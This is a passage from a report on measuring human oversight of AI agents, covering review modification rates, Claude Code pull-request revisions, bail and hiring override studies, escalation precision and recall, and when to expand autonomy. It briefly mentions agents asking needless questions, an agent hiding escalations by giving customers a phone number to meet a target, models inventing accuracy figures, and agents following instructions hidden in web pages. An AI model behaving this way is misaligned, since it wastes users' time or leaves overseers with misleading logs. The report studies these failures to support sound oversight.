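Two people should check part of the sample, because they will often disagree. When two members of Watanabe's team independently sorted the reasons developers had rejected agents' code, they agreed in 68.5% of cases. Their kappa was only 0.49, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They had to infer the reasons from whatever comments the developers had left, so recording the reason at the time of rejection should reduce the guesswork.

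### A 20% modification rate with 3% material corrections

Suppose the agent drafts 1,000 replies. The reviewer changes 200 of them and refuses none, and the shop then has all 200 changes checked:

| Kind of change | Number | Share of modifications | Share of all drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction of a material error | 30 | 15% | 3% |
| Added context | 50 | 25% | 5% |
| Style preference | 110 | 55% | 11% |
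| New error | 10 | 5% | 1% |
| **Total** | **200** | **100%** | **20%** |

The reviewer improved 80 replies in ways that mattered and made 10 worse. The review may well be worth paying for, but the reviewer corrected material errors in far fewer than one reply in five. The 3% figure leaves out errors that the reviewer missed, so it is not the agent's error rate. If the reviewer catches half of the material errors, the agent makes them in 6% of drafts.

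Suppose the shop then gives the agent a style guide and access to phone notes, so the reviewer no longer has to change the style or add context. The reviewer modifies only 40 of the next 1,000 drafts, and unmodified approval rises from 80% to 96%. The agent would pass the common 95% threshold for working alone, although it makes as many material errors as before.

A more useful reviewer can also have a low modification rate. A reviewer who changed 50 of 1,000 drafts and corrected a material error in 45 of them would prevent more harm than the reviewer who changed 200.

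A sample gives a rougher answer. If the shop checked 60 modifications and found 9 material corrections, the 95% confidence interval for their share would run from about 8% to 26% of modifications, or 1.6% to 5.2% of all drafts. The shop could conclude that most modifications were not material corrections, but it would need a larger sample to tell whether the share of all drafts with material corrections was closer to 2% or 5%.

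### What developers change in agents' code

Watanabe and colleagues studied 567 pull requests that developers had created with Claude Code between February and April 2025, in 157 public projects. They compared these with 567 pull requests written without an agent, by the same developers in the same projects. A pull request consists of one or more commits, or saved sets of changes, and the study counted it as unrevised if it merged with only its first commit. As shares of all pull requests, the results were:

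| | Made with the agent | Made without it |
|---|---|---|
| Merged with a single commit | 261 (46.0%) | 302 (53.3%) |
| Merged after further commits | 214 (37.7%) | 214 (37.7%) |
| Closed without merging | 92 (16.2%) | 51 (9.0%) |

Developers merged fewer of the agent's pull requests than of their own (83.8% against 91.0%), but revised both equally often before merging. The 37.7% revision rate therefore isn't evidence that the agent's code needed unusually many corrections.

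The number of commits is an imperfect measure of modification. A developer may add a commit to finish the work without any reviewer asking for it, or may make a correction by rewriting the first commit, which leaves the count unchanged. People also did not make all of the revisions themselves, since at least one later commit named Claude as a co-author in 88 of the 214 revised agent pull requests.

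The study also sorted the revisions by purpose, and many served more than one:

| Purpose of the revision | Share of the 214 revised pull requests |
|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | 47.7% |
| Updating documentation | 29.0% |
| Restructuring code | 27.1% |
| Improving code style | 23.4% |
| Project housekeeping | 21.0% |
| Adding or changing tests | 16.4% |

Bug fixes come closest to corrections of material errors. They appeared in 102 of the 567 pull requests (18%), and some were clearly important. In one case, the agent's code only issued a warning when a file operation failed, and the revision made the program stop instead of continuing with possibly corrupted data. But nobody rated how serious the bugs were or checked whether the revisions introduced new ones. The 18% is evidence that people often found something to fix, but it doesn't measure how much harm they prevented.

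#### Most rejections came without a reason

Watanabe and colleagues conclude that developers rejected the agent's pull requests mostly because of circumstances in the project rather than flaws in the code, but their data are too incomplete to support this. Of the 92 rejected pull requests, 59 had no explanation and one had comments too ambiguous to classify. Four had a stated technical problem, such as poor design or a broken interface. If all 60 unclear cases were also technical, the total would be 64, so the share rejected for technical problems could be anywhere from 4% to 70%.

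The explained cases show that a rejection does not always mean the work was poor. In 11 of them, developers had chosen another solution, and in five they only wanted to run automated checks and never intended to merge. Counting every rejection as a failure by the agent would include all 16.

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined a narrower kind of work, in which agents try to make software run faster. Acceptance varied widely with the project's history:

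| Project's history with the agent | Fixes accepted |
|---|---|
| Never seen before | 37% |
| Seen, but nothing merged | 31% |
| 1–4 pull requests merged | 51% |
| 5–19 merged | 58% |
| 20 or more merged | 70% |

Maintainers may learn which tasks suit the agent, or simply come to trust it. But a project that accepts almost anything will also reach 20 merges sooner than a strict one, so the trend could appear even if no project changed its standards.

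The study also compared 41 fixes by GitHub's Copilot that developers merged without comment with 70 that they rejected without comment. The two groups had similar descriptions and changed similar amounts of code. The merged fixes came from projects that accepted a larger share of agent work overall (77% against 45%) and had typically merged far more from Copilot. One project owner, who had merged seven of the project's eight other agent pull requests, accepted a fix after 18 minutes. Another project, which had merged two of 14, closed a fix after a week without comment.

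The merged fixes may still have been better code, since length and layout are poor guides to quality. They also deleted a larger share of lines, so the groups weren't identical. Even so, an operator comparing rejection rates between two teams should first give both teams some of the same proposals. Otherwise, a difference in the teams' strictness could look like a difference in the agent's quality.

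### Plans and permission prompts

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of requests to take a single action. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. There is good reason to think so, because a permission prompt may show only a technical command, while a plan explains what the agent is trying to do, so users can compare it with what they wanted without knowing what each command does.

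But a plan also contains more to object to. Suppose a plan involves *k* separate choices, and the user has a 3% chance of objecting to each one, independently of the others. The chance of at least one objection is

1 − 0.97^*k*

With 16 choices, this comes to 38.6%. Long plans could therefore be rejected at the observed rate even if users examined each choice no more carefully than a permission prompt.

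Rejecting a plan also wastes less work, because the agent hasn't started the task and only has to revise the plan. Some users may reject several plans while they work out what they want, and the shop's scheme would class many of those rejections as added context or preference. The 39% shows that people use plans to redirect the agent, but not that they notice more of its mistakes.

A fair test would give people the same task with the same planted flaw, presented at random as either a plan or a series of commands. If more people stopped the flaw when they saw the plan, the operator would have reason to move some of the review to the plan stage. But the agent may still run a harmful command that wasn't in the plan.

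### Judges who overrule a risk score

Researchers have studied overrides for much longer in courts and companies, where they can sometimes track the outcomes. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 bail cases decided by 62 judges in a large American city. For each defendant, the judge saw risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

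By law, the judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, which meant missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime, so the researchers could judge every override by that one standard. A judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, the algorithm would release the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

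Some of those low-scoring defendants were in jail, so Angelova and colleagues had to estimate how they would have behaved if released. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so when a judge released nearly everyone in a risk group, those defendants' behavior showed roughly how the whole group would behave. Without this step, the data would have been consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

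On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, a 15% increase. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, so their override rates would not have identified them. They also overrode it at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. Even with an average of about 610 cases per judge, the estimates were generally too imprecise to show reliably how any one judge performed. An operator with 50 overrides per reviewer should be very cautious about ranking reviewers.

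The result also doesn't apply to every court, since the Wisconsin judges studied by Ben-Michael and colleagues did better than the recommendations on two of three outcomes. The two studies used different methods, scoring formulas and judges, which is a reason to measure overrides locally instead of assuming they help or harm.

### Managers who overrule a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 companies hiring for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call center work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. Managers could still hire whomever they preferred. The study counted an exception when a manager hired a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one.

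Turnover was a serious problem for these companies, since half of new workers left within about 99 days. Managers who made more exceptions tended to hire people who left sooner, even after the researchers controlled for applicants' test scores. Among the roughly one-quarter of hires with data on hourly output, the study found no sign that exceptions led to higher productivity, which might have made up for the shorter stays.

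The records didn't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one turned down an offer would appear to have overruled the test. The study also compared managers rather than individual decisions, so some of the exceptions may have been excellent choices. It shows that frequent overrides can be a warning sign, but a company would still need to check which ones were mistakes.

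An average can also hide differences between kinds of change. In sales forecasting, Fildes and colleagues found that managers' adjustments typically helped for only just over half of products. Suppose the shop's reviewer lowers 40 refund amounts and raises 40, and a blind check finds that 30 of the reductions and 15 of the increases were right. Overall, 56% of the changes were right, which makes the reviewer look barely useful. But 75% of the reductions were right, compared with 38% of the increases, so the shop could keep the reductions and ask for a second opinion on the increases. It could compare large and small changes in the same way.

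### When people added value

The better judges in the bail study seem to have used relevant facts that the algorithm didn't have. To test this, Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted each judge's decisions using only the information that the judge and the original algorithm shared. The better judges' actual decisions were better than the predicted ones, so something else they knew was probably helping them. The other judges' decisions were worse than the predicted ones, which suggests that their extra information mostly made their decisions worse.

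In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances when setting bail. The other judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. These judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had committed a serious violent offense while on release. Angelova and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, but it shows why knowing something the system doesn't justifies an override only if the extra information is relevant.

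Extra knowledge can also help an agent before it starts work. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, had an AI agent build sets of test problems that would be difficult for AI systems but still valid. They then gave the problems to a separate model that had played no part in building them, so a lower score meant harder problems:

| Direction from a person | Separate model's score |
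|---|---|
| None; the agent chose its own topic | 98.0 |
| First topic: one sentence | 83.1 |
| First topic: detailed instructions and chosen sources | 65.9 |
| Second topic: one sentence | 90.7 |
| Second topic: detailed instructions and chosen sources | 84.4 |

Detailed direction helped more than a single sentence on both topics, though much less on the second. Each set had only ten problems, and the result without direction came from a single run on a topic the agent chose. People gave directions rather than approving or refusing actions, so the experiment supports giving an agent what people know, but it didn't measure how much a reviewer would add at a checkpoint.

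### What does not carry over to agents

The bail algorithm and the hiring test each produced a simple rating from a fixed set of facts. An agent can read a long email, search a database and ask questions, so it may already have much of the information that gave the best judges their advantage. It can also make mistakes that a scoring formula can't, such as inventing an order number or following an instruction hidden in a web page.

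Those mistakes may be easier for a person to correct, because a reviewer can compare a $90 refund with an $80 order, whereas a judge has to predict how someone will behave over the coming months. The high failure rate among judges is therefore more relevant to reviewers who make predictions, such as whether a goodwill payment will keep a customer, than to those who check facts.

Judges and hiring managers also chose mainly between existing options, such as releasing or detaining a defendant. A reviewer who edits an agent's work can create a new option, which may be better than the original or contain a new mistake. Studies of overrides don't measure that risk, so the blind check has to cover the changed version as well as the original.

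An operator can also give an agent the missing fact, whereas the bail algorithm couldn't use a judge's knowledge of a defendant's finances. If the shop's reviewers often say they changed a refund because of a phone call, the shop can add the phone notes to the agent's records for a random half of cases. Changes marked "missing information" should then become less common in that half. If they don't, either the agent isn't using the notes or the phone calls weren't the real reason for the changes.

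## Whether agents escalate the right cases

An agent that can read the phone notes has less reason to hand cases to a person, so the shop's escalation rate should fall. Managers usually welcome this, because every escalation takes somebody's time. But the rate also falls when an agent stops recognizing hard cases, and then no reviewer sees them.

Let *h* be the share of cases that need a person, *m* the missed escalation rate, and *f* the share of routine cases that the agent escalates. Then

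escalation rate = *h* × (1 − *m*) + (1 − *h*) × *f*

A fall in the escalation rate is progress if it comes from fewer hard cases (lower *h*) or fewer needless handovers (lower *f*), but not if it comes from the agent missing more of the cases that need a person (higher *m*).

### Two agents and the same 1,000 cases

Suppose two agents each handle the same 1,000 cases, 50 of which need a person:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
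|---|---|---|
| Cases escalated | 120 | 60 |
| Escalated cases that needed a person | 40 | 30 |
| Routine cases escalated | 80 | 30 |
| Cases needing a person that the agent missed | 10 | 20 |
| **Escalation rate** | 12% | 6% |
| **Precision** (escalations that needed a person ÷ all escalations) | 33% | 50% |
| **False escalation rate**, as a share of escalations | 67% | 50% |
| **False escalation rate**, as a share of routine cases | 8.4% | 3.2% |
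| **Recall** (cases needing a person that reached one ÷ all cases needing one) | 80% | 60% |
| **Missed escalation rate** | 20% | 40% |

Agent B misses twice as many of the cases that needed a person. It still looks better on any dashboard that covers only escalations, because it escalates half as often and a larger share of its escalations are justified.

Agent A's 80 false escalations are 67% of all its escalations but 8.4% of the routine cases. It seems to waste the reviewer's time by the first measure, but to handle routine work well by the second. The first measure also changes with the mix of cases. If 100 of the 1,000 cases needed a person, and agent A escalated each kind as often as before, false escalations would fall to 49% of all escalations, while the share of routine cases escalated would stay at 8.4%. That share is therefore the better measure for comparing agents that do different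 work.

The shop's escalation rate could also fall from 12% to 6% without the agent missing a larger share of hard cases. If agent A got better at recognizing routine cases, it might escalate the same 40 hard cases and only 20 routine ones. Or the shop might fix a confusing returns policy, so that only 25 cases needed a person and the agent escalated 20 of those along with 40 routine ones. The missed escalation rate would be 20% either way.

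### Who decides that a case needed a person

The people who label the cases may decide that one needed a person because a company rule required human approval, because the agent was about to make a mistake, or because the customer asked for a human.

Armesto and Kolb count an escalation as correct if human review changed the outcome or confirmed an approval that the rules required. When their travel-booking agent escalates an international trip and a manager approves it unchanged, the escalation is correct because the agent had no authority to book the trip. If a company counts an escalation as correct only when the reviewer finds a mistake, it will treat many proper escalations as false.

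This definition still depends on how good the reviewer is. Suppose 10 of agent A's 40 justified escalations were required approvals and the other 30 contained a fault, but the reviewer caught only half of the faults. The shop would count only 25 justified escalations out of 120, a precision of 21% instead of 33%. If it then told the agent to escalate less, it would be blaming the agent for the reviewer's misses. A reviewer can also make a needless escalation look justified by wrongly changing a correct refund, because the review then changed the outcome.

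The labels should therefore come from someone other than the reviewer who handled the case. *AI Agent Human in the Loop, How to Measure Its Effectiveness*, a guide from the customer service software vendor Qiscus, recommends having people label a sample of real conversations without regard to what the system did. Armesto and Kolb also suggest reporting how often the people judging the cases disagree.

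Automated evaluations of customer service agents make similar distinctions. *SCOPE* (2026) turns written policies into automated checks. It assesses whether an escalation was warranted, which requires the whole conversation, separately from whether it happened, which requires only the agent's last reply. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) classifies a correct handover as "appropriately transferred", an outcome separate from both failure and success by the agent alone.

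In the same evaluation, the automated judge is instructed to consider only information that was available to the agent. This is a fair way to judge the agent, but if the agent pays a refund because a customer record is out of date, the shop should still count the case as a miss by the workflow.

### Finding the cases that nobody escalated

The shop can estimate precision from the escalated cases, which a person has already seen. Recall also depends on the cases the agent handled alone, some of which it should have escalated. Complaints and planted hard cases reveal only some of these, so to estimate how many there are, the shop has to have a person judge a random sample of the cases the agent handled alone.

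Small samples give imprecise estimates of the missed escalation rate because misses are rare. Agent B left 940 cases unescalated, and 20 of them (2.1%) needed a person. If the shop checks 100 of the 940 and finds two misses, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 7%, or 5 to 66 missed cases among the 940. The agent correctly escalated 30 cases that needed a person, so its missed escalation rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 69%. If the same rates held for a year and the shop checked 1,000 unescalated cases, finding 21 misses would narrow the range to about 30% to 50%.

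Mistakes by the person checking can also greatly distort the result. If they wrongly mark 2% of routine cases as needing a person, a check of all 940 cases would produce about 18 false misses on top of the 20 real ones, and Agent B's missed escalation rate would appear to be 56% instead of 40%. Having a second person check every apparent miss takes little extra time and removes most of these errors.

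The shop can learn more from the same effort by checking risky cases more often. Suppose it checks a random half of the large refunds and a random 5% of everything else. To estimate the total number of misses, it counts each miss found among the large refunds as two and each miss found elsewhere as 20. The estimate is unbiased as long as every case has some chance of being selected.

### When an agent should escalate

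Escalating every case would bring the missed escalation rate to zero but defeat the purpose of having an agent. The agent needs a rule for when a case is doubtful enough to be worth a person's time. That rule can use the value of a review, which was calculated earlier for a whole class of actions but can also be calculated for a single case.

Let *p* be the chance that the agent is wrong about this case, *L* the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, *c* the reviewer's catch rate and *t* the cost of a review. If the agent acts alone, the average loss is *p* × *L*. If it escalates, the shop pays for the review and still bears the loss from errors that the reviewer misses, so the average cost is *t* + *p* × (1 − *c*) × *L*. Escalating is cheaper when

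*t* + *p* × (1 − *c*) × *L* < *p* × *L*

which simplifies to

*p* > *t* ÷ (*c* × *L*)

The catch rate is in the denominator, so a weaker reviewer raises the threshold. With a review that costs $3, the agent should escalate when its chance of being wrong is above:

| Reviewer's catch rate | An error costs $400 | An error costs $12 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.75% | 25% |
| 50% | 1.5% | 50% |
| 13.6% | 5.5% | Never |

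In the bottom right cell, even a case that is certainly wrong isn't worth escalating, because each $3 review would save an average of only $1.63. The shop has to improve the reviewer or reduce what an error can cost, because having the agent escalate more can't make up for a weak reviewer.

The threshold rises a little further if the reviewer also spoils sound proposals. With *b* as the false block rate and *K* as the cost of each wrong block, the rule becomes

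*p* > (*t* + *b* × *K*) ÷ (*c* × *L* + *b* × *K*)

When errors are expensive, an agent that follows this rule will produce many false escalations. At a threshold of 1.5%, a case that just meets the threshold has a 98.5% chance of being fine. So agent A's false escalation rate of 67% is not evidence that it is too cautious. Agent A sends 60 more cases to review than agent B, which costs the shop $180. If the ten extra cases it catches each contain a $400 error and the reviewer corrects half of them, the shop avoids $2,000 in losses. Agent B would be the better choice only if an error cost less than $36.

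The rule covers doubt about whether an action is right, but it doesn't cover whether the agent is allowed to take that action. An agent that is 99.9% sure it has found the best international flight must still escalate if it has no authority to book one. Escalating to a person is also not always the best way to resolve doubt. Armesto and Kolb propose that the agent ask the user when a request is ambiguous and look for a current source when a document is out of date.

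#### From the reject option to learning to defer

This kind of rule goes back at least to C. K. Chow, an engineer who worked on machines that read printed characters. He published papers in 1957 and 1970 on when a machine should refuse to classify a character. In his "reject option", each refusal carries a fixed penalty, and the machine refuses when its chance of error is greater than the penalty for a refusal divided by the penalty for an error. With a perfect reviewer, the formula above gives the same threshold, *t* ÷ *L*.

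A fixed cost for refusing ignores the fact that people are better at some cases than others. Research on "learning to defer", including work by Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) and by Mozannar and Sontag (2020), trains a system to take account of how well a particular person would do on each case. Suppose the shop's agent and reviewer have these chances of being right:

| | Agent | Reviewer | Value of escalating, with a $400 error and a $3 review |
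|---|---|---|---|
| Refund amounts | 90% | 95% | +$17 |
| Suspected fraud | 70% | 60% | −$43 |

An agent that escalated whenever its confidence was below 80% would decide refund amounts itself and escalate suspected fraud, when it should do the opposite. Low confidence is a reason to escalate only if the reviewer is likely to do better than the agent. To apply this rule, the shop would have to measure its reviewers' accuracy separately for each kind of case.

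### Tests of when language models escalate

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight language models on records of human decisions. The models predicted whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender had approved a loan, whether people had labeled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would rate higher. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person.

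Most tests included a sentence saying how accurate a simple statistical rule was for cases like this one. By varying that accuracy, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju could estimate the level at which each model escalated half of the time:

| Model | Accuracy at which it escalated half of the cases |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
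| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% |

A figure over 100% means that, on the fitted trend, the model would escalate more than half of the cases even if the rule were always right. None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, since the models hadn't been told how to weigh errors against escalations. But the thresholds affect how an operator should interpret a change in the escalation rate. Replacing GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini, for example, could lead to far fewer escalations simply because GPT-5-mini acts on weaker evidence.

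The models also misjudged their own accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated each model's confidence from how often it escalated when it had no accuracy figure. The model was overconfident in 201 of 304 comparisons (66%). GPT-5-mini's estimate of its own accuracy averaged 80%, close to the actual 78%, but the estimate was 38 percentage points too low in one group of loan decisions and 27 points too high in one group of Wikipedia comments.

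Overconfidence has the same effect as a lower threshold for acting. If an agent should act only when it has at least a 75% chance of being right, but overestimates that chance by 10 points, it will act on cases where the true chance is as low as 65%.

#### Telling the model what errors cost

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as an escalation. The best policy was therefore to escalate whenever accuracy was below 75%. They also tried giving the models more room to reason before answering. The share of correct choices between acting and escalating was:

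| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Told the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Told the costs, with more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The best results came from training Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that multiplied the chance of error by its cost. The model then made the right choice almost every time, even on the film ratings, which were not in its training. But this test gave the model the accuracy figure it needed for the calculation, and the training had not taught it to estimate its own chance of error. When the figure was removed in two of the tasks, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%. The share of correct choices fell to about 84%, and to between 48% and 68% when errors cost four times as much as escalations.

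Writing the costs into an agent's instructions solves only part of the problem, because a deployed agent seldom gets a reliable accuracy figure for each case. The experiment also treats the recorded human decision as the right answer. In the loan task, a model was right if it matched the lender's decision, whether or not the borrower would have repaid. The experiment's escalation threshold therefore assumes that the reviewer is never wrong. If the reviewer catches half of the errors, the agent should escalate when its accuracy is below 50%, instead of 75%.

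### How often Claude Code asks questions

Usage data show how often an agent stops to ask, but not whether it needed to. According to a summary reposted by CFA UK, an association for investment professionals, Anthropic's February 2026 study found that Claude Code stops for clarification on the most complex tasks more than twice as often as people interrupt it. Anthropic also reports that the agent asks more than twice as often on these tasks as on the simplest ones, and takes this as a sign that the model has some awareness of its uncertainty.

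That interpretation is reasonable, since harder tasks should raise more questions, but an agent that asked pointless questions at every step of a long task would produce the same pattern. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that features such as plan mode may affect how often it stops. The comparison with interruptions is also inconclusive, because a user who has just answered a question has less reason to interrupt.

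The reasons for stopping were also mixed. Anthropic had its model classify why Claude Code stopped in a sample of 500,000 completed turns:

| Reason for stopping | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval or confirmation before acting | 11% |

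A request for a missing password is easy to justify, because the agent can't continue without it. It's harder to judge whether the agent should have asked the user to choose between approaches. The operator could have the agent privately record which approach it would take before it shows the user the options. If users pick that approach 95% of the time, most of the questions probably changed nothing, though asking could still be justified if a wrong choice in the other 5% of cases would waste days. If they pick it 60% of the time, the questions prevented a lot of unwanted work.

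The agent's own decision to stop matters more as tasks get harder, because people seem to be less involved in each step. On Anthropic's public API, 87% of actions in the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% in highly complex tasks. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

### Escalating too early or too late

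Precision and recall usually treat each conversation as either escalated or not, but a handover can also come too late to help much. Qiscus' *AI Escalation Management* describes a study by the company's own researchers that judged each message separately. Qiscus' *Single vs Multi Agent AI for CS* says the study used 100 real customer service dialogues and was published at ICADEIS 2026, an academic conference. Annotators decided that 3,612 of the 4,265 messages, about 85%, should go to a person.

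A system that used a single agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 29% of the messages that needed a person and 8% of the routine ones. When the researchers divided the work among several specialized agents built on the same model, the system flagged 54% of the routine messages. Qiscus doesn't report what share of the messages that needed a person were flagged in this second setup, but the system's combined accuracy score implies roughly 85%.

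The 29% is a share of messages, so it doesn't mean that 71% of customers never reached a person. A system that should hand over at the third message but does so at the tenth misses seven messages, yet it still escalates the conversation. The measure therefore picks up delay, which a count of escalated conversations would miss.

High precision is also less impressive when most messages need a person. Qiscus' *5 Best LLMs for Customer Support, Based on Our Own Research* reports 96% precision for a single-agent system built on GPT-4.1, but choosing messages at random would have given about 85%. The system still missed 36% of the messages that needed a person. In the example with agents A and B, where 5% of cases need a person, choosing at random would give only 5% precision.

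Qiscus sells a product with several specialized agents, so it has an interest in the comparison. It also says it tested only two models on one dataset, without repeating the tests. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports more encouraging figures for an agent that sorts urgent customer cases. Precision and recall for handovers were both above 90%, although the evaluation relied partly on synthetic scenarios. At 90% for both, agent A would escalate 50 cases and miss only five that needed escalation.

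#### A field experiment at Alibaba

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied what happens after a person takes over a chat from an AI agent. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly assigned 647 customer service workers on its shopping platform Taobao either to supervise an AI agent on standard chats or to handle every chat themselves. The experiment covered 680,676 chats, of which fewer than 10% were standard enough for the agent. Software monitored the agent and escalated chats that seemed likely to fail, and workers could also take over unprompted.

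The agent made chats shorter and had little effect on how often customers came back about the same problem, but customers gave the standard chats substantially lower ratings. Workers could usually preserve the quality of service when the software escalated a problem beyond the agent's abilities, but they were less successful when it escalated because the customer was already frustrated. They also put less effort into these chats, sending fewer messages and offering fewer solutions.

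Workers who stepped in on their own before the customer became upset did better. This suggests that the software should have escalated earlier, but Alibaba randomized workers, not the timing of handovers, so customers who became angry may have started with harder problems. A stronger test would have the software flag chats at the first sign of frustration and immediately escalate a random half of them.

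*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) proposes a way for a model to hand its work to a larger model, rather than to a person, partway through a task. The model keeps updating its estimate of whether it will eventually succeed, and at each point decides whether to continue or hand over. For customer service, the estimate would also have to include how much patience the customer has left.

### How escalation targets can hide unresolved cases

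Customer service managers often track the containment rate, the share of conversations that an automated system resolves without a person. But all conversations that end without a handover may be counted as resolved. Qiscus points out that customers who give up are then not counted as failures.

Suppose a manager sets a target of 10% for escalations, and the 1,000 conversations in a month change like this:

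| | Before the target | After the target |
|---|---|---|
| Handed to a person | 200 | 100 |
| Resolved by the agent | 650 | 660 |
| Abandoned by the customer | 150 | 240 |
| **Containment rate, if abandoned chats count as resolved** | **80%** | **90%** |

The containment rate rises by ten percentage points because 100 fewer customers reach a person, but the agent resolves only ten more conversations. The other 90 customers have given up.

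An agent can also meet the target by giving customers a phone number or a link to a help page, so that they still end up talking to a person but the log shows no escalation. *SCOPE* gives an agent no credit for escalating if it only provides a phone number, an email address or a general support page. It does count a promise that a person will get in touch as a handover, so an operator should also check that somebody did.

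A conversation that ends normally may not have solved the problem. In the Taobao data, customers contacted the platform again about the same issue within seven days after 43% of chats. Ratings fell during that experiment while repeat contacts barely changed, so an operator who tracked only repeat contacts would have missed the customers' dissatisfaction. Ratings are also incomplete, because customers rated only 17% of chats.

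Qiscus advises investigating sharp changes in the escalation rate rather than trying to push the rate down. A manager who needs a target could set a limit on the missed escalation rate and check it with random samples. With a limit of 25%, agent A would pass at 20% and agent B would fail at 40%, even though B escalates half as often.

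## Using the measures together to expand or reduce autonomy

An agent can stay within a limit on missed escalations and still make too many mistakes in the work it proposes, and its reviewer can approve most of them. To decide how much review an action class needs, an operator has to read several measures together:

| Pattern in one action class | What it supports |
|---|---|
| High unmodified approval, high catch rate, few later failures | Less review, starting with a trial |
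| High approval, low catch rate | Repairing or replacing the checkpoint, because it is failing |
| High approval, catch rate unknown | No change until someone has tested the reviewers |
| Many rejections, mostly right | Keeping review and fixing what causes the errors |
| Many rejections, mostly wrong | Better reviewers or clearer rules |
| Many modifications, mostly style or missing facts | A style guide or better records for the agent, then new measurements |
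| High approval, high catch rate, many later failures | Showing reviewers more, because they can't see the real errors |
| Few escalations, high missed escalation rate | A rule that sends these cases to a person |

High approval with a low catch rate is the easiest pattern to misread, because the log looks the same as a safe agent's. Two extra measurements tell them apart. Let *i* and *c* again stand for the intervention rate and the catch rate, and let *s* be the share of interventions that stopped a real error. The reviewer stops real errors in *i* × *s* of all proposals. That is also the agent's error rate multiplied by the catch rate, so

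error rate = *i* × *s* ÷ *c*

The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. The operator can use it to compare the harm errors would cause with and without the reviewer.

### Three actions and three decisions

Suppose the shop's agent drafts replies to customers, issues refunds of up to $50, and changes the bank details that the shop uses to pay suppliers. A person reviews everything for three months. All of these numbers are invented, and the counts of reviews leave out the planted errors:

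| | Replies | Small refunds | Bank details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals reviewed | 3,000 | 2,000 | 60 |
| Approved unchanged | 2,880 (96%) | 1,970 (98.5%) | 51 (85%) |
| Changed or refused | 120 | 30 | 9 |
| Interventions that stopped a material error | 34 | 24 | 8 |
| Planted errors caught | 85 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 18 of 20 |
| Estimated error rate | 1.3% | 6% | 15% |
| Loss per error | $20 | $30 | $15,000 |
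| Average loss per action without review | $0.27 | $1.80 | $2,222 |
| Average loss per action with review | $0.04 | $1.44 | $222 |
| Cost of each review | $1 | $1 | $15 |
| Loss the shop will tolerate per action | $0.50 | $0.50 | $50 |
| **Decision** | **Less review** | **Redesign** | **Keep and strengthen** |

Refunds have the highest approval rate, but their checkpoint is the only one failing. Under the common 95% threshold, the agent would handle both refunds and replies unsupervised. If the shop pooled all three classes, the unmodified approval rate would be 96.9%, and the agent could start changing bank details unsupervised too.

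Replies are a good candidate for less review. The reviewer catches most errors but finds few, so the agent probably makes few. Reviewing a reply costs $1 and avoids an average loss of only $0.23.

For refunds, neither keeping nor removing the reviewer brings the loss below $0.50. The reviewer's catch rate could be between about 13% and 29%, but even at 29% the agent's errors would cost about $1.25 per refund without review. Suppose the shop adds an automated check that compares each refund with the order and sends only the mismatches to the reviewer, with both amounts on the screen. If the check flags 100 of the 120 wrong refunds and 60 sound ones, and the reviewer stops 90 of the 100, 30 errors get through, the loss falls to $0.45 per refund, and the reviewer handles 160 cases instead of 2,000.

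Reviewing bank details saves the shop many times what it costs, but the errors the reviewer misses still cost more than the shop will tolerate. The shop therefore keeps the reviewer and also calls the supplier, on a number already on file, before sending money to a new account. The 90% catch rate may also be an overestimate, since a quarter of the proposals in that queue were planted.

Reversibility alone would have given a poor ranking. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme would put every reply in the least reversible class, although a bad one costs the shop only $20. Restoring an old account number takes seconds but doesn't bring back a payment. Waghmare and Sufi warn that an action can be compensated for and still do serious harm, and that having a refund or delete function doesn't prove that the consequences are limited.

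### From full review to sampled review

For the replies, the shop could proceed like this:

1. Set the tolerable loss before seeing any results. At $20 per error, a limit of $0.50 per reply allows an error rate of 2.5%.
2. Measure approvals, changes and refusals for replies alone, and have a colleague check the changes blind.
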